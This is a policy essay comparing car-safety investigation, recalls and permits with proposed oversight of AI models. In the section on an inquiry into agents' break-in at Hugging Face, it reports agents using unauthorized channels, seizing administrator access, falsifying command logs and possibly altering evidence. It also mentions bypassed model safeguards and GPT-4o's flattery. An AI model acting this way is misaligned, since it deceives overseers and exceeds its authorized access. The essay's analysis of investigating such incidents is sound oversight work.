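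The board's statement of probable cause puts the operator's failure to watch the road first. It then lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, followed by Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. All six of the board's recommendations went to organizations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. They correct the impression a casual reader could get from the order of the causes, that the crash was mainly one employee's fault.

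### What changed after Tempe

| | Changed | Still the case in November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Two employees in each car; live monitoring of attention; Volvo's braking left on; no one-second delay; past positions kept after reclassification; a separate safety department | A full safety management system was not due until 2024 |
| Arizona | The governor suspended Uber's testing on March 26, 2018 | Other companies could test with an operator on the same terms as before |
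| Pennsylvania | Testing guidance in July 2018, which officials said the crash had significantly influenced | Companies could test without applying for a permit |
| NHTSA | New guidance in October 2018 | Companies did not have to submit a safety assessment, and the agency did not evaluate those it received |

The city of Tempe also put rocks on the median near the crash site to replace a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath.

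Uber made most of its changes before it resumed testing in December 2018, eleven months before the NTSB's final report. The NTSB had told Uber about safety problems during the inquiry, but Uber had also commissioned an outside review, so the changes can't all be attributed to the board. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber sold its self-driving division to the self-driving developer Aurora in January 2021, before its own deadline for completing its safety management system.

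The board had less success with the regulators. It asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from companies testing automated cars and to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. At the time, 16 companies had voluntarily submitted an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA (2020) replied on March 6, 2020, within the 90 days allowed, but in 2026 a company could still put a robotaxi with conventional controls on the road without federal permission.

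### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a board to review major cyberattacks. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes the board as modeled on the NTSB. The article introduces the NTSB as an investigator of air disasters, which suggests that aviation was the main inspiration rather than road crashes such as the one in Tempe. Senator Mark Warner had pressed for such reviews after the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached government networks through a software supplier. Representative Jim Langevin doubted that the model would suit cybersecurity.

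The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 and published three reviews. The last, in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Like the Tempe report, the review traced a technical failure to how a company was run. Microsoft cooperated, which mattered because the board could not compel anyone to.

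The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which housed the cyber board, wanted Congress to give the board's members subpoena power. Some of those members were executives who worked full time for private companies, so a subpoena might force a company to hand confidential records to a rival's executives. At the NTSB, by contrast, company engineers assist as parties but don't vote on the findings.

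DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have given the board a basis in law. Outside experts, including people from security companies and software suppliers, would have served two-year terms in a personal capacity. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2024) held a hearing on the board that January, but Congress did not pass a law.

In January 2025 DHS dismissed the board's members by memo, ending their inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. Four Democratic senators later asked DHS to restore the board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*, but DHS had not done so by the summer of 2026.

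The NTSB has lasted much longer, partly because only an act of Congress can abolish it, but its members are less secure. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democratic member, who sued to get his job back (Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Press NTSB Nominee on Brewing Legal Fight* (2025)). A president who can replace members at will may influence an inquiry without closing the agency.

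### Proposals for an AI board

In November 2026, lawmakers from both parties proposed a new review board that would cover AI as well as cybersecurity. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the bill after a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents used by the federal government and closer coordination between technology companies and the federal cybersecurity agency.

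Covering both subjects makes sense because an event such as the Hugging Face break-in involves both. A board that Congress creates by law would also be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board was. The law would still need to let the new board demand evidence, or it would depend on the goodwill of the companies it investigates, as its predecessor did.

Other proposals would supply only parts of an investigation system. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report incidents but gives nobody subpoena power to investigate them. An AI "kill switch" bill would require companies to preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (automatically recorded operating data), according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes a House group that plans to have developers,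 independent experts and officials brief lawmakers together after AI incidents. These briefings could be quick, but lawmakers would hear mainly what the participants chose to tell them.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

No public board investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI instead let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety organization). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation and its results.

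The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the material.

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. This cooperation made the findings more reliable, but the researchers could not have compelled it if OpenAI had refused.

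The inquiry covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, 2026. OpenAI chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the software store through which the agents later communicated. It chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. The inquiry left out earlier events in training, where agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

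The researchers agreed to investigate seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers also did not examine how the behavior had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

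| | NTSB on Tempe | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Federal law | Agreement with OpenAI |
| Power to demand evidence | Subpoena | None |
| Scope | Set by the board | Agreed with OpenAI |
| Company's safety management | Examined in detail | Excluded |
| Control over the published text | The board | The researchers, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Time from the event to the report | 20 months | About six weeks |

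The speed of the AI inquiry was a clear advantage because AI developers release new models every few months, and a report that took 20 months might describe systems no longer in use. The NTSB partly makes up for long inquiries by publishing facts early and warning companies while an inquiry is under way, and an AI board could do the same.

### Replaying what a model did

AI investigators can have far better records than most crash investigators. Investigators of the Tempe crash had to infer the operator's thoughts from the direction of her gaze. An AI agent may leave millions of words of reasoning and a list of every command it ran. Wijk and colleagues could trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it, and reconstruct how a plan spread.

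Three researchers could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran some of the agents under investigation. The researchers checked samples by hand and warned that their AI assistants made errors and showed poor judgment. A permanent board could use models from several developers, so that it would at least not rely on the company under investigation for both the evidence and the tools to analyze it.

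Replaying a log also differs from repeating the event. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. In the break-in, hundreds of agents were also reacting to one another. An investigator could rerun a model many times to measure how often it misbehaves, but would need access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

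Even a perfect replay would show only what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, not why training had made them inclined to act that way. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For deeper inquiries, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behavior changes. This resembles Uber's simulation with corrected software, but retraining a large model could cost far more than rerunning a crash simulation.

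### Who controls the evidence

Uber supplied most of the data on the Tempe crash, but the NTSB could check much of it against other sources. Volvo's factory-installed recorders confirmed the car's movements. The streaming records contradicted the operator's account, and police tested visibility on the same road at the same time of night. Outside evidence is scarcer when an incident happens on a developer's own computers. Hugging Face had records of the attack on its servers, including the time it cut off the intruders, but it could not see how the agents had organized themselves inside OpenAI.

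The agents could also interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. When OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, agents had already gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. They also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts.

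A duty to preserve records, as in the kill switch bill, would help only if the agents could not alter those records. Crash recorders in cars serve a similar purpose, but a car has little ability to tamper with its own recorder. An independent party could also hold a copy or a digital fingerprint of the logs so that investigators could detect later changes by the company.

### Publishing a cause

The NTSB could explain exactly how Uber's software lost track of Herzberg without giving anyone a way to hurt people. But a full account of an AI incident could serve as instructions for repeating it, for example if a model had found a new way into a company's servers or helped someone make a weapon.

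Security researchers often give a software maker time to fix a flaw before disclosing it. An AI board could follow that practice and keep the most dangerous details in a restricted annex. The delay would be less useful for an open-weight model, since copies already downloaded would keep the flaw.

Someone other than the developer should decide what is too dangerous to publish, since companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. In the METR and Redwood report, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased the rest and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, a claim readers cannot check.

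### Learning without blame

The usual argument for separating investigation from blame, as for protecting incident reports, is that people are more open when they have little to fear. Engineers may admit that they ignored a warning, and companies may share data that they would otherwise give only to their lawyers. This openness may make the next accident easier to prevent. The ban on using NTSB reports in damages suits gives companies some of this protection.

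Wijk and colleagues had a similar concern. They wrote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this. Unlike the NTSB, investigators who rely on voluntary access need to be invited back, which gives them a reason to be gentle.

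Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly addressed "OpenAI's organizational failures". He wanted to know what the company knew and when, and why it had apparently carried on as usual despite warning signs.

The Tempe inquiry shows how much investigators can miss because of such an omission. If Uber had limited the NTSB to the car's behavior in the last few minutes, the board would still have found the classification errors and the delayed braking. But it would not have learned that Uber had removed the second employee, rarely checked its cameras and had nobody with a safety background in charge. Those findings are probably more useful to other companies than the details of software that Uber soon replaced.

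The NTSB can investigate management without assigning blame because the law restricts how people may use its reports rather than what it may investigate. An AI law could likewise bar the use of an investigation board's conclusions in damages suits and, in return, require developers to give the board full access to records and staff. Victims would then be unable to rely in court on what might be the best available explanation of their injuries. Letting them use the factual record, as the NTSB does, would reduce that disadvantage.

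OpenAI had no such legal protection, which gave it a reason to keep its decisions out of the inquiry. Members of Congress asked the company for key records, with little success. California's attorney general opened a separate investigation, according to Mission Local. An attorney general can demand evidence, but does so to establish whether a company broke the law, and poor safety management can be legal.

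## Recalling a car and recalling a model

An investigation can explain why a product failed, but someone still has to fix the copies people are using. US vehicle law handles this through recalls, and NHTSA can check afterwards whether the fix worked. Lawmakers have written or proposed powers over general-purpose models, but these are mainly for stopping a model, with much less on repairing one.

### From complaint to remedy

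Congress created the recall system in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects. A 1974 amendment also required them to pay for the remedy.

The act defines a defect loosely, as any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. A defect leads to a recall only if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. In 1975 a federal appeals court made the term more precise in a case about General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels had broken, often after owners overloaded the trucks with camper bodies. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including failures from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee but excluding normal wear with age. Foreseeable misuse later became the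 central issue with driver assistance, because a driver who stops watching the road is misusing the system in a way its maker can easily predict.

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation checks owners' complaints, crash reports, manufacturers' data and news stories for signs of defects. If it sees a worrying pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for records of similar failures. It can then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which its staff may test vehicles and study how often the failure happens and how dangerous it is. If they conclude that there is a defect, the agency asks for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can publish an initial decision, hold a public meeting and order the recall, which the company can fight in court, though few cases get that far.

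Companies call a recall voluntary when NHTSA has not ordered it, but the law still requires a manufacturer to act once it decides that its product has a safety defect. Within five working days, it must send NHTSA a report describing the defect, the number of vehicles, the remedy and how it found out. It normally has 60 days to write to owners, and it must then repair or replace the vehicle or refund its price. The free remedy covers vehicles up to 15 years old. The manufacturer must then file eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, as Alex Ansley, who heads NHTSA's recall management division, reminded Waymo in a 2026 letter.

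If the failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The query can lead to a second recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

### Tesla Autopilot

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S drove under a truck trailer crossing the highway. Autopilot was controlling the car's steering and speed, and neither the software nor Brown braked. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that June and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reasoned that Tesla had not designed the car's emergency braking for vehicles crossing its path, and that Brown should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds.

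The NTSB reached a different conclusion in September 2017. It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention, but added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The board recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check drivers' attention. NHTSA had treated the driver's duty to supervise as a reason not to find a defect, while the NTSB considered whether the car made it too easy to neglect that duty.

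NHTSA later moved closer to the NTSB's position. In August 2021 it opened a new investigation after 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The following month, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped them detect emergency lights, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA wrote to ask why, and pointed out that manufacturers must report a safety defect even if they fix it by remote update.

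Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, although Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was an over-the-air update that made warnings more prominent and added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering on roads other than the highways it was meant for. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to the feature.

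Soon afterwards, Shladover wrote in Scientific American that this was too weak. Ford and General Motors used infrared cameras to monitor where drivers were looking, while Tesla had mostly added warnings and still let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes, including at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. At the same time, it opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate, citing its own test results and crashes of cars that had received the update. Part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse.

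The recall came more than seven years after Brown's death. Much of the delay came from disagreement over what counted as a defect, since the update itself could be sent to cars over the air.

### Waymo and the school buses

The second case moved much faster. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, that changed how the company's cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on even though the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

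The dates in the table come from the recall report, NHTSA's opening file for the investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and its letter to the company (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The last entry comes from Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

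| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new software reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22, 2025 | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on; this is the first case the company knows of |
| October 17, 2025 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation after media reports |
| October 30, 2025 | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix |
| November 5 to 17, 2025 | Waymo updates all affected vehicles |
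| December 2, 2025 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 3, 2025 | NHTSA sends its formal request for information |
| December 10, 2025 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo finished the repair 23 days before it filed the recall, but the filing put the defect, its origin and the repair date on the public record, so NHTSA could later test whether the repair had worked. Waymo owned every affected car, so it did not have to send letters to owners. It reported 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

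Waymo's fix was in doubt before the recall. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were traveling to and from school. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer wrote that five of the violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo offered reassurance about software updates. The rollout began that day and took nearly two weeks, so some of those cars may not have had the new software yet. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during school travel times and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo agreed to the recall but would not suspend service.

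Incidents continued after the rollout ended. The NTSB is investigating several in Austin, including two on January 12 and 14, 2026. When NHTSA opened its query in November, it reported that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

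The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it appears. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year later. Suppose NHTSA counted incidents right up to the query and the cars met school buses at a steady rate during term time. Roughly four-fifths of the incidents would then fall after the fix even if it had changed nothing, and a smaller majority could mean it had helped. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the rate.

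Even so, NHTSA has good reason to ask questions. Waymo's remedy was meant to make its cars wait for school buses, so continued failures matter even if they have become rarer. The later incidents may also have a different cause, which NHTSA's query is supposed to identify.

### Powers to stop or withdraw a model

California's vetoed SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act take different approaches to stopping a model. The table is based on their texts.

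| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act, Article 93 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | The developer must be able to shut the model down | The Commission may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| Trigger | Applies before training of a covered model begins | Where "necessary and appropriate" | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
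| Procedure | The developer sets out in advance when it would shut down | The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider | Provisional order, chance of a hearing, then a final order |
| Duration | None specified | None specified | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 for a final order, renewable |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, then 30% for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for willful violations |

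SB 1047 required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, which meant stopping its training and the operation of any version they controlled. They also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could order a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The penalties in the table applied when a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The duty was more like the emergency stop in a robot cell than a recall, because it required a working switch and left most decisions about using it to the developer. Mission Local notes that California left this duty out of SB 53.

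Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no separate test of this kind for requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can make commitments that the provider offers during the dialogue legally binding, which might allow a model to stay on the market with extra safeguards. A provider that ignores a request risks the fine in the table.

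Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The U.S. House text lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. "Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending". The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.

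Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0. The developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on the request within 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If the developer waits until day 10, the ruling may come on day 40, and the order lapses on day 45 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. If the developer asks on day 1, the ruling is due by day 31, and the provisional order expires by day 38 because it ends seven days after the ruling. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs new findings to renew it.

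The bill gives developers some protection against orders that last longer than necessary. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must answer a request to lift an order within 14 days. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but it generally cannot challenge a provisional order until a final one follows. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days without ordinary court review. That is a heavy burden if the Secretary is wrong, but it is hard to avoid if the power is to work in an emergency.

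A separate part of the bill comes closer to a recall. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who could recommend corrective actions. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The government could order a further assessment of how the developer carried out the corrections, much as a recall query checks a remedy. If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

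NHTSA has an office of specialists who investigate defects, but the FRONTIER Act does little to create an equivalent, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. A single definition in the bill establishes the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run most of the system. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and it will expire in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

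Two other House members announced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. It would also require developers to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

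The two bills conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress wanted both bills, it would have to decide whether Commerce or Homeland Security could stop a model.

### Where these powers came from

Section 8, its sponsors' summary, SB 1047's shutdown provisions and Article 93 do not mention vehicle recalls. Section 8 is closer to a permit suspension than to a recall, since it temporarily stops an activity and does not require the company to notify users or repair the product at its own expense.

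The EU's AI Act adapted its definitions of recall and withdrawal from a 2008 regulation. That regulation is part of the general product law from which the Act also borrowed its rules for high-risk systems. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back from those who use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal means keeping a system off the market while it is still in the supply chain. European cars come under separate approval rules, to which most of the AI Act does not apply, so the Act's definition of recall is linked to car recalls through general product law. Both definitions refer to AI systems, and the Act does not explain what it means to recall a model.

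*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on incident response in industries including cybersecurity to propose that developers prepare a range of measures for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. A developer could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability such as access to outside tools, forbid some uses or, most drastically, shut the model down. Section 8 also allows partial restrictions, for example on particular users, purposes or channels of access, but the resemblance does not show that its drafters used the paper.

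### The suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could force a model off the market without a recall law. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic suspended access to both models. It may have had little choice, since an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality.

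The Commerce Department used its power over exports. *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the department's letter threatened Anthropic with prosecution. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). But the order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), and Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order.

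Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government allowed some US companies to use Mythos again two weeks later. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, after a review by the department.

The order took effect far faster than NHTSA could have forced a recall on an unwilling manufacturer, but it gave outsiders much less of the information that makes a recall useful. Waymo's report identified the faulty software, described how it malfunctioned and gave the date of the repair. Anthropic's customers received no comparable official account of what was wrong with the models or what had changed by the time the models were available again.

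The FRONTIER Act would require the government to state its basis for a similar order if the order rested on imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still rely on export law and describe its concern as national security. But the bill's exclusivity clause covers action taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of such a risk, so a court might have to determine the government's real reason.

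### Rolling back a hosted model

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can replace the model for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, too flattering. The new version praised bad ideas and could reinforce users' anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, began withdrawing it on April 28 and took about a day to restore the previous version.

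OpenAI blamed a combination of changes to the model's training. One of them gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt that the new model was slightly off, but the results of automated tests and a trial with a small group of users were good. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

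Waymo's fleet is a better comparison for this kind of service than Tesla's customers. Waymo owned its cars and updated them all within two weeks, whereas Tesla's remedy depended partly on individual owners' choices. A recall is still useful when a company can correct its product in a day, because the easier a fix is, the easier it is to make without telling anyone. This makes NHTSA's 2021 letter to Tesla a useful precedent. OpenAI published an explanation voluntarily, and no regulator checked whether the rollback had solved the problem.

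A reporting duty for AI could work like the one for cars. A developer that changed a model to correct a serious danger would have to report what had happened, which versions had the fault and when it had replaced them. The regulator could then check for the same failure a few months later. Developers adjust their models all the time, so the duty would have to exclude routine changes to keep the number of reports manageable.

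### Copies that nobody can retrieve

An open-weight model is much harder to recall. Its developer can stop distributing it and publish a corrected version, but cannot withdraw or correct copies people have already downloaded. O'Brien, Ee and Williams limited their proposals to models a developer offers through a service it controls, because most of the restrictions would be unenforceable for open-weight models.

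Car recalls miss some vehicles because owners ignore the letters or older cars change hands. But states register vehicles, so a manufacturer can usually find the current owner's address, and the owner has a reason to accept a free repair. Nobody keeps a register of people who have downloaded a model, and anyone who wants the dangerous capability has good reason to refuse the corrected version.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent some forms of evasion. Unless it provides otherwise, an order suspending a model also covers modified versions of that model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The order binds the developer, related companies and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A stranger who downloaded the model months earlier is probably not acting in concert with the developer, and may live in another country. For open-weight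 models, a decision before release therefore matters far more than any power to recall them afterwards.

### What counts as a defect

The failure in the school bus case was easy to define because traffic law requires drivers to stop. An investigator can tell from video whether the car stopped. No such rule covers most of what a general-purpose model does, and some errors are inevitable.

The appeals court's test from 1975 is hard to apply for the same reason. Suppose people ask a model ten million health questions a day, and it gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 answers. That would be 100 dangerous answers a day. This is a significant number of failures, but the model might still be more reliable than the websites its users would otherwise consult. A regulator would have to choose a standard of comparison before it could call the model defective.

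The Autopilot recall suggests a more workable approach for some dangers. NHTSA examined whether Tesla had done enough to prevent foreseeable misuse, and did not have to show that the software steered badly. It is equally foreseeable that users will try to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, and testers can measure how often the model's safeguards fail. The reported reason for the June 2026 order, that officials had bypassed Anthropic's safeguards, fits this idea of a defect. Deciding how strong the safeguards must be is difficult, because determined attackers may get past almost any of them. Regulators and Tesla argued over a similar question for years, even though supervising a car is a much narrower task.

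Section 8 avoids the term "defect" and relies on the scale of the possible harm. This makes sense for an emergency power but leaves out most of the problems a recall system handles. GPT-4o's flattery and a robotaxi that drove past school buses would both have fallen far below the threshold.

### When the fix causes a new fault

The school bus defect and GPT-4o's flattery both began with updates that had other purposes. A remedy is also an update, so it can have side effects too. Waymo can test a fix by rerunning its software through recorded and simulated encounters with buses, and it knows broadly what else its cars have to do. A developer that trains a model to refuse one kind of request may find that the model also refuses harmless ones, or gives worse answers on an unrelated subject that nobody thought to test.

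Going back to an earlier version is safer in one respect, because the developer already has experience with it. But the earlier version will still have its faults, perhaps including a security weakness that the update had fixed. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o because it was recent and had worked acceptably. A developer may not have this option if earlier versions share the capability that makes the model dangerous.

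Waymo's later recalls show that a company can reduce the danger before it has a complete remedy. In May 2026 it recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). All the affected vehicles had already received an interim remedy. In June, after temporarily restricting freeway driving, Waymo recalled software that had trouble with construction zones. An AI developer could similarly disable a model's internet access while working on a lasting fix.

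Under section 8, a repaired model would normally remain suspended at first, because an order also covers modified versions. This prevents a developer from escaping the order by making a trivial change and calling the result a new model. But the government would need people who could judge repairs quickly, or users would have to wait for a model that was already safe.

### The cost of withdrawal

In most recalls, owners can keep driving their cars until the repair, and regulators advise them to stop driving only for the worst defects. But suspending a model stops all its uses at once, including those unrelated to the danger. A hospital may summarize records with the same model a criminal uses to write malicious code. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, whatever they were using it for.

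People can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested, including some who relied on the older model for emotional support. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. A regulator that ordered a model withdrawn for safety could expect the same reaction, though OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o for that reason. A model that flatters its users may be especially hard to withdraw, because the people most at risk from it may be the ones who most want to keep it.

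SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem by directing developers to consider how a shutdown might affect critical infrastructure. Section 8 allows narrower restrictions but does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm a suspension would cause. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggested that developers and their customers agree in advance on when a developer may limit or withdraw a model. Businesses could then keep a second model ready, as a taxi company keeps spare cars.

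## Permits for robotaxis and licences for AI models

Unlike recalls and emergency suspensions, which deal with products people are already using, a permit lets a government set conditions before a product reaches the public and tighten them later. California has required permits for self-driving cars since 2014 and has used this power against two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo. Senators and researchers have proposed licences or pre-release checks for AI models, but Congress has not enacted any.

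### California's permit stages

California's first rules, which took effect in September 2014, allowed testing only with a driver behind the wheel. In April 2018 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gained the power to issue two more permits, one for driverless testing and one for deployment, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Deployment means operating on public roads outside a testing program. The DMV overhauled the rules in April 2026, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table shows the sequence for a driverless passenger car.

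| Permit | Who supervises the car | Test miles needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver in the driver's seat | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody in the car | 50,000 with a test driver |
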